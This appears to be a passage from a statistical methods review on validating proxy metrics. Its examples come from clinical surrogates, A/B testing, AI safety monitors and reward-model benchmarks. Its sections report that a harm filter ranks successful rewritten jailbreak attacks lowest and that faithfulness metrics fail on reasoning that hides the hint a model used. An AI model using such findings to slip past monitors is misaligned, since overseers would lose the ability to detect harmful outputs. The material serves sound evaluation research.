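Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers can't tell from the data whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones whose outcome improved. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of possible answers and rescale the surrogate so that it predicts individual benefits as well as possible in the worst case. If the data can't rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions, the rescaled surrogate shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring it. The method can carry a result over to a population with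 a different mix of patients, provided that similar patients respond in the same way in both populations.

Liu and colleagues point out that a positive result doesn't by itself rule out the surrogate paradox for average effects. Suppose half of patients gain 3 points on the surrogate and 1 on the outcome, while the other half lose 1 point on the surrogate and 2 on the outcome. The two measures move in the same direction for every patient, but the average surrogate rises by 1 point while the average outcome falls by half a point.

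### Shared sampling error

Online companies use past A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to one of two versions of a product, to choose proxies. A company's north-star metric, the outcome that matters most to it, might be profit over a year, which is too slow and noisy to decide a test lasting a few weeks. Analysts therefore look for a faster metric that responded to the changes in past tests the same way the north-star metric did.

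They usually estimate both effects from the same customers, which creates a problem. If chance puts more big spenders in the group that sees the new version, that group will browse more and buy more even if the new version does nothing. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, separates the two sources of agreement across experiments:

observed covariance = Σ₁₂ + Ω₁₂

The analyst wants to know Σ₁₂, the covariance of the true effects. Ω₁₂ is the covariance of the sampling errors, which depends on how strongly the two metrics are correlated among customers and shrinks as experiments get larger. Ω₁₂ would make a proxy look good even if every experiment had shown both groups the same product.

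A split-sample test avoids the shared error:

1. In each experiment, divide the customers at random into two halves.
2. Estimate the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the north star in the other.
3. Calculate the covariance of these two effects across experiments. The halves contain different people, so their sampling errors are unrelated, and the expected result is Σ₁₂.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

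Someone testing an AI monitor across several models can do the same by collecting two separate sets of answers from each model, then averaging the monitor's score on one and measuring the harm on the other. This makes the estimates noisier, because each uses only half of the data.

### Why an unbiased correction can rank worse

Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed methods that remove the shared error from the usual calculation. This gives a better estimate of Σ₁₂, but Provenzano asks whether it helps a company pick the best proxy. He gives an example with two candidates:

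| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared sampling error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, but it also has more shared error because it is more closely related to the north star among customers. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2 but does not reduce the noise from having few experiments. If the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.4 and the errors are normally distributed, the uncorrected ranking is right about 98% of the time and the corrected one about 69%. Making the corrected ranking as reliable as the uncorrected one would take 16 times as many experiments.

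The example works only because the better candidate has more shared error. Provenzano checked whether better candidates generally do, using an archive of 262 experiments from one consumer platform and 69 candidate proxies. The north star was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. The candidates' ranking by shared error, expressed as a correlation, had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with their ranking in the split-sample test (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). That interval is too narrow, because 55 of the candidates are averages of the same 14 basic metrics. For those 14 metrics alone, the correlation was 0.50 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.90).

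He then simulated archives of the same size with a known true ranking. He gave the exact value of the shared error to every correction that needed it.

| Method | Treatment of the shared error | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Deming slope | Keeps it and corrects only for noise in the proxy | 85.4% |
| Uncorrected correlation | Keeps it | 81.7% |
| Deming slope with covariance | Removes part of it | 78.8% |
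| Total-covariance slope | Removes all of it | 73.0% |
| Partially de-noised alignment | Removes all of it, on a different scale | 64.3% |

When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected correlation fell to 60.2%, below all four corrections in the table. Its earlier advantage had come from the information in the shared error.

Another method had almost no bias. On average, it overestimated the true correlation by 0.006, while the uncorrected method underestimated it by 0.187. But it ranked proxies less accurately, because random errors can change their order even when a bias common to all of them doesn't. In the same simulation, it ranked 72.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 81.9% for the uncorrected method, and found 35% of the five best proxies, compared with 67%.

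### Scoring proxies on separate customers

Shared error can also distort the test of whether a chosen proxy works. Provenzano ranked the candidate proxies on half of the experiments and checked the ranking on the other half. For this check, he assumed that the company launched a change whenever the proxy gave a significant result, and he recorded the average effect on profit for each proxy. He then rated each ranking method by the Spearman correlation between its scores for the proxies and these average effects.

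The uncorrected correlation's reward was 0.249 when the proxy and the profit were measured on separate customers, and 0.562 when both were measured on the same customers. With the same customers, the lucky draws that triggered a launch also raised the measured profit. Even with all true effects set to zero, the typical proxy appeared to raise profit by 0.83 standard errors when both were measured on the same customers, but by almost nothing when they were measured on separate ones.

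On separate customers, the methods that removed some or all of the shared error earned between 0.124 and 0.213, less than the uncorrected correlation. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, so the evidence is that six of the seven methods differed from the uncorrected correlation in the direction the simulation had predicted.

The two measures with the highest rewards, about 0.30, used only the association between metrics among customers and ignored the estimated effects. This kind of association misled doctors before CAST. It may have worked here because changes to a shopping site mostly act through the same steps of browsing and ordering, while a new drug can affect the body in ways unrelated to the surrogate. The result may not carry over even within a company. When Provenzano ranked proxies on the smaller of the platform's two product areas and scored them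 on the larger, the uncorrected correlation did better than both measures.

### When correction wins

Removing shared error matters most when that error favours the wrong proxy. For example, customers who click more often may also buy more, while misleading headlines raise clicks and reduce purchases. Suppose a good proxy has a true covariance with purchases of 1.0 and a shared error of 0.2, while clicks have a true covariance of −0.5 and a shared error of 2.0. The observed covariances are 1.2 and 1.5, so the uncorrected method selects clicks. Adding experiments of the same size only makes that wrong choice more certain.

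Correcting also works better than not correcting when the archive is large enough or the north star is measured well enough. Provenzano defines the north star's reliability as the share of the variation in its measured effects that comes from real differences between experiments. On his platform it was only 0.104, and at that level the total-covariance slope did no better than the uncorrected correlation even with 1,000 simulated experiments. At a reliability of 0.60 the slope did better with 262 experiments, and at 0.951 with 50. The Netflix researchers had tested this correction in simulations with a reliability of at least 0.976, where it should do well.

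The number of experiments can make an archive look more informative than it is, because a few experiments with unusually large effects may determine the result. Provenzano measures the effective number as

n_eff = (Σd²)² / Σd⁴

where d is the difference between an experiment's effect on the proxy and the average effect. If 99 experiments have a d of 1 or −1 and another has a d of 10, the effective number is about 4. For the typical proxy in Provenzano's archive it was 10, although there were 262 experiments.

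He recommends checking this number and comparing the shared error with the split-sample results before choosing a method. If the effective number is in the tens and proxies with more shared error tend to be better, a company should leave the shared error in. If the number is in the hundreds and the proxies' shared error has little relation to their quality, the company should remove it. These cut-offs come from one archive with a very noisy north star, so another company should also compare the methods on held-out experiments, using separate customers. A company has more reason to remove the shared error if it needs to know how strongly true effects are related, rather than which proxy is best.

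### Direction and segments

A proxy whose effects correlate well with the outcome may still give the wrong sign, as in the example with the four treatments. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, therefore combines three checks:

- Effect correlation, C, is Pearson's correlation between the effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Directional accuracy, DA, is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign.
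- The fragility rate, FR, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users.

The overall reliability score is

R = 0.6C + 0.2DA + 0.2(1 − FR)

The fragility rate should reveal cases like Simpson's paradox. Amudala tested the method on 50 simulated experiments made from advertising data and 30 from video recommendation data. The best proxies scored 0.80 and 0.62. Launching a change whenever one of these proxies rose led to the same decision as using the long-term outcome in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments.

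This agreement is weak evidence. The long-term outcome favoured launching in exactly those 79 experiments, so a company that launched everything without looking at the data would have done equally well. PROXIMA also chose the same proxies as a simple ranking by correlation.

Another problem with the advertising experiments is that Amudala made them by dividing the data at random into 50 parts, so the true effect was the same in every part. The best proxy's correlation of 0.42 with the outcome must therefore come from sampling error, which the proxy and the outcome shared because they were measured on the same users.

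Adding the three checks together can hide a failure in one of them. In the advertising data, a proxy based on early viewing had a correlation of −0.16 with the outcome but received a combined score of 0.65, higher than the best video proxy's, because the signs of its effects always matched. An evaluator would learn more from seeing the three figures separately.

The definition of fragility also misses a dangerous case. Amudala gives the example of a change that makes people watch more videos, which may be a good sign for new users but lead heavy users to tire of the service and leave. If viewing rises in both groups and the long-term outcome improves overall, PROXIMA marks neither group as fragile, because it compares each group's proxy with the outcome for all users. If the proxy fell among heavy users, correctly reflecting their worse outcome, PROXIMA would mark them as fragile. Comparing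 each group's proxy with that group's own outcome would fix both errors, but it requires enough long-term data on each group to tell a real change of sign from noise.

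## Reading inverted and flat responses

When a score fails a tracking test, the correlation alone doesn't show why. A value near −1 might mean that the score measures something other than harm, or that somebody mislabelled a column. A value near 0 might mean that the score doesn't respond to the harm, or that the harm barely varied. These faults need different remedies, and some are in the test rather than the score.

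### Four shapes and their causes

As the harm increases, a score can rise, stay flat, fall, or rise and then fall. Each row below gives two possible explanations for the same pattern and a check that distinguishes them.

| Shape | Rival explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | The score responds to the harm, or to something that accompanies it | Change the companion alone, such as the length of the text, and see whether the score moves |
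| Rising | The score rises within each group, or only the group averages differ | Calculate the correlation within each group |
| Flat | The score has reached its limit, or the harm barely varies | See which of the two measurements bunches up at one value |
| Flat | Noise hides the response, or there is none | Measure every condition several more times and average |
| Flat | There are too few conditions, or there is no response | Run an equivalence test |
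| Flat | Opposite trends cancel out, or there is no response | Plot each group separately |
| Inverted | Somebody reversed a sign or a label, or the inversion is real | Follow a few cases with obvious outcomes from the raw data to the final result |
| Inverted | Groups with different averages are mixed, or the score falls within each group | Calculate the correlation within each group |
| Inverted | The score measures something else, or chance reversed the order | Predict where the inversion should weaken, and test that on new data |
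| Rising, then falling | The peak is real, or due to chance | Add conditions around and above the peak |
| Rising, then falling | The score fails when harm is severe, or the severe cases involve a different fault | Compare mild and severe cases of the same fault |

A peak like the one in the earlier example of six coding assistants could come from a change in the type of fault. A mildly corrupted assistant might write careless code, which the monitor catches, while a severely corrupted one might write tidy programs with hidden back doors. Scoring the two faults separately would show whether the monitor fails to detect severe harm or back doors.

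A response that rises with harm also needs checking, because the score can still rank cases poorly. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), reviewers confirmed 25% of the alerts with low scores and 66% of those with high scores. The AUROC was 0.64, so false alerts often scored higher than true ones.

A score may also do well because it identifies the group a case came from. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that one signal of deceptive answers had an AUROC of 0.732 on ordinary prompts. The AUROC rose to 0.793 when the analysis included prompts that asked for false content, partly because the signal reflected which prompt produced the answer.

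Mishra and colleagues found the same effect when they compared 30 monitors that read a model's internal activity in different ways. Monitors that more closely followed the model's own decision to refuse also caught more harmful requests that the model had not refused, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the correlation was only 0.43 among monitors that read the activity at the end of the user's request, and 0.63 among those that read it just before the reply.

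### A harm score that ranks successful attacks lowest

Some safety scores are assigned to a request before the model answers it. Developers usually validate these scores by how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but someone using one as a filter wants to know whether the model would give a harmful answer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested the same score against both the harmfulness of the request and that of the answer.

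Their main score is computed from a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. A classifier trained on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests converts these weights into a number. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in original and rewritten form. Llama 3.1 8B answered the harmful ones, and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled each answer as harmful or not. An attack here means a harmful request, and it succeeds if the answer is harmful.

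| | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |
| 95% interval for that AUROC | 0.025 to 0.259 | 0.109 to 0.343 |

Rewriting made the requests more dangerous but harder for the score to detect as harmful. Among the rewritten requests, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time. The original requests show the same reversal, so rewriting did not create it, although that result rests on just five successes.

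A reversed sign can't explain this, because the same score with the same sign puts harmful requests above harmless ones. Differences between the five kinds of rewriting that Luo and colleagues used probably explain some of the inversion but not all of it. When the researchers subtracted each kind's average score, the AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444). Successful attacks had the lower average score in all five kinds, though three kinds produced only two successes each.

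The result also held when success was measured differently. Because language models can answer the same request differently each time, the researchers generated five more answers to every request, and the AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252. A second AI judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the AUROC was again 0.220. However, no person checked the labels, and the judges often disagreed on the wider set of attacks.

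That wider set contained a data error that every evaluator should check for. After a program stopped and restarted, it reused old results and attached them to the wrong requests. Unaltered requests should have received identical scores in every run, but some did not, which proved the error. Luo and colleagues regenerated the affected results, and their conclusions did not change. Random mismatches like these usually pull a correlation towards zero, so they are more likely to produce a false flat response than a false inversion.

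Across three language models and seven further attack methods, 12 of 23 AUROC intervals were entirely below 0.5 and none were entirely above it. But all 23 results used the same 200 requests, and the researchers estimate that together the results carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The pooled AUROC is 0.313 (interval 0.212 to 0.422).

### Why recognising harm goes with failure

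Luo and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting weakens the features that mark a request as harmful and separately changes whatever controls whether the model complies. This doesn't explain why the original requests show the reversal.

A simpler explanation for both is that the most obviously harmful requests get the highest scores and also the most refusals. Mishra and colleagues found evidence for such a shared cause using a classifier that used only the words of each request. Among harmful requests, it tended to rank those that a model refused above those that the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.62. A score may therefore be lower for harmful requests that succeed without measuring anything about the model's inner workings. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that seven other monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered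 ones, and attributes the gap to a cause that affects both model and monitor.

If refusals cause the inversion, it should be weaker in a model that seldom refuses. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 original requests and 70 of the rewritten ones. A score built from Mistral's own attention had an AUROC of 0.470 for predicting which rewritten requests would get harmful answers, which is close to chance. The equivalent AUROC was 0.078 for a Qwen model that gave harmful answers to only 10 of the rewritten requests. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

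### What the inversion does to a filter

Luo and colleagues turned the score into a filter by choosing thresholds that should block 5% or 10% of harmless requests. They then applied it to the 100 rewritten attacks.

| Share blocked | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Successful attacks | 14.8% (4 of 27) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |
| Failed attacks | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 80.8% (59 of 73) |

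Successful attacks tend to score above harmless requests and below failed attacks. Across all traffic, the chance of a harmful answer would therefore rise with the score and then fall. The lowest-scoring requests are mostly harmless, and the model would refuse most of the highest-scoring ones anyway.

This order explains why the filter is still better than none. The filter reduces successful attacks from 27 to 23 at the 5% threshold and to 19 at the 10% threshold. At the 5% threshold, it stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would for the same number of blocked harmless requests. But most of the attacks it blocks would have failed anyway.

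The filter reduces the number of successful attacks, but it removes a larger proportion of the failed ones. As a result, the share of passing attacks that succeed rises from 27% without a filter to 35% at the 5% threshold and 58% at the 10% threshold. A low score is therefore not a sign that an attack will fail. The rising share also makes the filter look harmful, although removing it would let more harm through.

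The inverted ranking explains only some of the successes that the filter missed. At the 5% threshold, the researchers attribute 24% of the missed successes to the inverted ranking and 53% to requests that the filter would have missed even in their original form. At the 10% threshold, they attribute 53% to the inverted ranking.

To test whether the readings contained any information about success, Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict each attack's outcome from the same internal readings. Its AUROC was 0.930 on attacks it had not seen in training, 0.875 on a kind of rewriting absent from its training data, and 0.725 on a separate collection of 350 attacks, where the best text-only classifier scored 0.651.

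The problem therefore came largely from the training label. If the new classifier blocked as many attacks as the old filter did at the 5% threshold, only 6.2% of the attacks it missed would succeed, or about 4, compared with the 23 that the old filter let through. This comparison doesn't measure how many harmless requests the new classifier would block, so it isn't enough to decide which filter a company should use. The new classifier's AUROC also depends on who judges whether an attack succeeded, and it fell from 0.930 to 0.883 with the second judge's labels.

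### A metric inverted on correct answers only

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their overseers would like to use it as evidence of how the models reached their answers. The reasoning is faithful if it produced the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tests automatic measures of faithfulness against human annotations.

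One standard metric removes the steps of the reasoning one at a time and records how much the probability of the model's answer changes. For reasoning with T steps and a final answer a, it is

(1/T) Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|

The metric should be higher for faithful reasoning, because the answer then depends on the stated steps. The researchers compared it with the annotations on 633 pieces of reasoning from two models. The AUROC was 0.349, with an interval from 0.305 to 0.389. This is below 0.5, so the metric tended to rank faithful reasoning below unfaithful reasoning.

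Splitting the cases by whether the answer was correct showed two different failures. The AUROC was 0.333 on correct answers (interval 0.264 to 0.408) and 0.470 on wrong ones (0.402 to 0.538). The metric is inverted in the first group, and the data show no clear response in the second. The average values show the same pattern:

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
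| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

The overall figure of 0.349 mostly reflects comparisons between correct and wrong answers rather than comparisons within either group, because about 57% of the pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful piece of reasoning compare a correct answer with a wrong one. Unfaithful reasoning was much more common with wrong answers, so just predicting unfaithful reasoning for every wrong answer gave an AUROC of 0.696.

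Angdembay and colleagues propose that when a model has solved a problem, it can work out the answer again if one step is missing, so the answer's probability hardly changes and the metric is low. Reasoning written to justify an answer chosen beforehand may support that answer only as a complete text, so removing a step changes the probability a lot. On this account, the metric measures how tightly an answer depends on the exact text, not faithfulness, and on correct answers it is lower when the reasoning is faithful. Wrong answers may give no clear response because a model that has made an honest mistake can't reliably return to the same answer either.

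The researchers then tested the metric on new data. They gave two models problems that the models had first answered wrongly, this time with a hint containing the correct answer. They kept the cases in which a model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared these with problems the models had solved unaided. The metric was inverted again, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251. But the mechanism predicts low values on problems that a model can solve unaided, so this result supports the mechanism more than it shows that the metric is inverted in general.

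GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, did much better than the metric. It read each question and the model's reasoning, without seeing the correct answer, and rated how unfaithful the reasoning was. Its AUROC was 0.782 on all 1,303 annotated cases, 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. Pooling the four models whose reasoning it read partly inflated the last figure, since the judge reached only 0.60 to 0.66 within each model. Even so, pure noise in the annotations of wrong answers can't explain the metric's result, because no method could have predicted such annotations better than chance.

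A difference between groups needs its own test. For the removal metric, the gap of 0.136 between correct and wrong answers has an interval from 0.035 to 0.235, so it is probably real. Another signal counted unsupported steps, meaning those that did not follow from earlier ones. It beat chance on correct answers (0.626) but not detectably on wrong ones (0.541). The interval for that gap runs from −0.013 to 0.182, so the data do not establish a difference. Even on correct answers, the signal was weak evidence about faithfulness. It reached 0.622 on the full set of correct answers, but simply counting all the steps reached 0.620, and the share of unsupported steps was close to chance at 0.528.

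An error in the benchmark's documentation could also have reversed the study's findings. The documentation swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so an evaluator who relied on it would have reported the inversion for wrong answers and the flat response for correct ones. Angdembay and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the documentation has since changed.

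### Whether to flip the sign

An inverted score carries information. Reversing its sign turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so Luo and colleagues' 0.220 would become 0.780. However, the reversed score may be useless or dangerous outside the cases where the inversion was found.

A filter that used the flipped version of Luo and colleagues' score would first block the requests with the lowest original scores, most of which are harmless. The flip helps only among requests already known to be attacks. A security team could use it to decide which of those attacks to investigate first, but a filter wouldn't need it because it could just block them all.

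Flipping the faithfulness metric raises its overall AUROC to 0.651, which is still below the 0.696 from knowing whether the answer is wrong. On wrong answers, the flipped metric's AUROC is only 0.530. A company that adopted it for its overall AUROC would have almost no protection when the model is wrong.

Choosing the sign after seeing the results also makes useless scores look useful. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 1 − AUROC for some scores whenever their AUROC on the evaluation data is below 0.5. These scores have no natural direction because they come from methods that don't use harm labels. But the reported value can never fall below 0.5, so a random score would average about 0.61 with 10 harmful and 10 harmless cases, and about 0.55 with 27 and 73. Choosing the sign on one set of cases and reporting the AUROC on another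 removes this bias.

New data from the same source may not be enough, since whether a score rises or falls with harm can depend on the setting. Luo and colleagues tested a version of their score on machine-translated requests, again to see whether it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUROC was 0.802 in Chinese and 0.778 in French, but 0.228 in Japanese. They attribute the Japanese result to the translation software, which had made the requests unusually similar to one another. An evaluator who had seen only the Japanese results might have flipped the score, reversing a ranking that worked in Chinese and French.

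A flip is therefore a new hypothesis, and an evaluator should treat it like one:

1. State a mechanism for the inversion, and use it to predict where the inversion should be strong, weak or absent.
2. Fix the new sign and any threshold before collecting more data.
3. Test the flipped score on new cases from the setting where people will use it, including harmless cases and every important group.
4. Compare it with a score trained directly on the outcome, which may make the flip unnecessary.

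An inverted score that passes testing after its sign is flipped still needs further checks. Training a model against the score can reverse how the score relates to harm. A relationship that holds across cases may also reverse when the system is changed, as the surrogate paradox shows.

### What a flat line can hide

Llama Guard 3 can judge requests as well as answers. On Luo and colleagues' 100 rewritten attacks, its verdicts on the requests had an AUROC of 0.507 for success, with an interval from 0.500 to 0.521. This is consistent with the classifier flagging all 27 successful attacks and 72 of the 73 failed ones. Yes-or-no verdicts this saturated can't rank attacks, whatever the model has detected, so the narrow interval around 0.5 isn't strong evidence that the classifier can't tell successful attacks from failed ones. Before rejecting such a classifier, an evaluator should look at the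 probability behind each verdict.

Test sets can also saturate. Mishra and colleagues found that every monitor of a model's internal activity reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test requests, so that test could not be used to pick the best one. On a harder set, the original version of one well-known monitor fell to 0.62, while Llama Guard 3 reached 0.81.

If the score varies but the reference outcome hardly does, the problem is a narrow range of harm, and the remedy is to add conditions that differ more. If both vary but seem unrelated, noise may be hiding a response. Random errors in the score weaken a correlation just as errors in the reference do:

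observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the reference)

If the true correlation between the score and the harm is 0.8 and the measurements of each have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.4. Averaging four independent measurements of each would raise both reliabilities to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.64. If the score does not track the harm at all, the correlation would stay near zero after averaging.

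It also helps to include a method that should detect the harm, such as the classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on outcomes or the AI judge in the faithfulness study. If no method detects the harm, the problem may be the test conditions or the reference outcome.

### Showing that a response is flat

A non-significant correlation does not show that there is no correlation, because the interval around the result may be wide, as in the earlier example of ten conditions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles. In almost all of them, the claim rested on a non-significant result.

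Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the score's relation to success was the same for all five kinds of rewriting. The usual test looks for a significant difference between kinds. When they simulated that test on data like theirs, they found a significant difference about 16% of the time, both when there was none and when they had reversed the relation for one kind. A non-significant result would have been uninformative, so they did not rely on the test.

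No finite sample can show that a correlation is exactly zero. An equivalence test asks instead whether the data can rule out every correlation large enough to matter. Lakens describes a method called two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin m, the smallest correlation that would matter in practice.
2. Test whether the data rule out a correlation of −m or lower.
3. Test whether they rule out a correlation of m or higher.
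4. Call the response flat only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and m.

Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible conclusions. The examples below use a margin of 0.3 and the approximate interval for Pearson's correlation given earlier.

| Conditions | Observed correlation | 90% interval | Conclusion |
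|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.28 | Flat, within the margin |
| 50 | 0.15 | −0.09 to 0.37 | Undetermined |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 | The score is related to the harm |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Related, but too weakly to matter |

The main drawback is that two one-sided tests need many conditions. Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, calculated the minimum number needed to classify a response as flat, even if the observed correlation is exactly 0. The minimum is 32 conditions for a margin of 0.3 and 272 for a margin of 0.1. To have an 80% chance of classifying a response as flat when the true correlation is 0, a study needs about 93 and 854 conditions, respectively.

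Shieh recommends a different test that can classify a response as flat at any sample size. With few conditions, however, a flat result is weak evidence that the score is unrelated to harm. With 25 conditions and a margin of 0.2, the test gives a flat result only if the observed correlation is within about 0.02 of zero. This happens about 8% of the time for a score with no relation to harm, and about 5% of the time for one with a true correlation of 0.2. An evaluator with 25 conditions would do better to report the interval and call the result undetermined.

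An evaluator who only wants to show that a score is not useful in its intended direction can skip step 2. Both flat and strongly inverted scores then count as failures. For a margin of 0.3 and a true correlation of 0, skipping step 2 reduces the number of conditions needed for an 80% chance of success from about 93 to 68.

Whether a response counts as flat depends on the margin, which is the smallest difference that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate back pain on a 100 mm scale. The margin there is 9 mm, because patients report feeling slightly better after a change of that size. Lakens suggests that researchers with no such standard use the smallest effect that their study could reliably detect. This is practical, but a company that can afford to test only a few conditions could then justify a wide margin and call a moderately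 good monitor flat.

For a monitor, a company can base the margin on the lowest detection rate it would accept. Suppose it can tolerate false alarms on 5% of harmless cases and would not run a monitor that caught less than 10% of harmful ones. If the scores for harmful and harmless cases are normally distributed with the same spread, that minimum corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. The company could then treat an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 as flat.

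By that standard, the faithfulness metric is flat on wrong answers, since even its 95% interval, from 0.402 to 0.538, lies just inside the margin. With a stricter margin of 0.45 to 0.55, the same data would be inconclusive, because the interval includes moderate inversions. Someone who chose between those margins after seeing the interval could reach either conclusion.

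## Testing a reward model by the models it trains

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the highest score. Each comparison has a request, a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more rejected answers. A reward model r passes the comparison if

r(y⁺) > the highest r among the rejected answers

Guessing passes half of the comparisons that have one rejected answer and a quarter of those that have three.

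Ranking accuracy is popular because it is cheap. It requires only labels saying which answer is better, not a measurement of how good each answer is. But developers build reward models to train policies and select their answers, so what matters is how good those answers become. The decisive test treats each reward model as one condition:

1. Collect reward models that differ in quality, including some poor ones, and record each one's benchmark score.
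2. Train a separate copy of the same policy on each reward model, with the same requests and settings. Repeat each run with new random seeds.
3. Measure the trained policies in a way that depends on none of the reward models, such as human votes or answers that a program can check.
4. Correlate the benchmark scores with the policies' improvement.

Training so many policies takes a lot of compute, which is why most studies have fewer than 20 reward models. Best-of-N sampling is a substitute that takes less because it requires no training. The policy generates N answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and the evaluator measures the quality of the highest-scoring answer.

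### The first tests in 2024

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, predicted what people thought of models trained with the reward models. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model.) They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests. For each of nine popular reward models, they paired its top-ranked answer to every request with a lower-ranked one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

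The nine policies were tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. After 12,190 votes, the policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four of them were rated slightly below the original Llama model they were trained from, which had 1178, though the differences were within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 produced a policy rated 1204, while the 20-billion version, which was more accurate at picking correct answers, produced one rated 1173.

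Reward models' ranking accuracy on human votes from earlier Chatbot Arena comparisons best predicted the ratings of the policies trained with them. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and those ratings. How well each reward model ranked 20 language models barely predicted the ratings. Training depends instead on telling apart answers to the same request. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings.

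With nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also had many measures to choose from, since they compared seven in each of seven categories of request on the human votes alone. A useless measure would reach 0.77 a little under 1% of the time, so 49 independent useless measures would have about a 31% chance of at least one doing so. The real chance is lower because the measures overlap. The benchmark and the ratings also came from users of the same website, who may like the same style of answer. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly.

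Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used no human votes. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten then took a turn as the gold reward model, whose scores counted as the truth, while the other nine served as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

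(J_proxy − J_start) / (J_gold − J_start)

J is a policy's average gold reward. J_start is the value before any optimisation, J_proxy is the value after optimising for the proxy, and J_gold is the value after optimising for the gold reward model. If the three values are 2, 5 and 6, optimising for the proxy gained 3 of the possible 4 points, or 75% of the possible improvement.

The Spearman correlation between the proxies' accuracy and this share was 0.753 for best-of-N sampling and 0.610 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The 90 pairs provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would, because they reuse the same ten reward models.

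Wen and colleagues then tried to improve the test. Scoring five answers per request instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the standard deviation across repeated samples of test answers, which was about 0.04. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per request generally worked better than adding requests. But ranking the extra answers takes more human comparisons, and with a fixed labelling budget, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-N and was not significant for PPO.

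Comparisons between middling and poor answers were the most predictive for best-of-N, while PPO called for comparisons between the best answers and middling ones, probably because PPO changes the policy more and so depends more on how the reward model orders very good answers. The test requests should also resemble those used in training, since the correlation for PPO fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the test requests with reworded or new ones.

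### Better benchmarks and the gap between selection and training

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a reward model test, using 14 reward models and two policies. They worked in mathematics, where people agree on what a right answer is. They mainly measured the degree of overoptimisation, which is how far the reward and the true result diverge as the reward model is used to pick from more answers.

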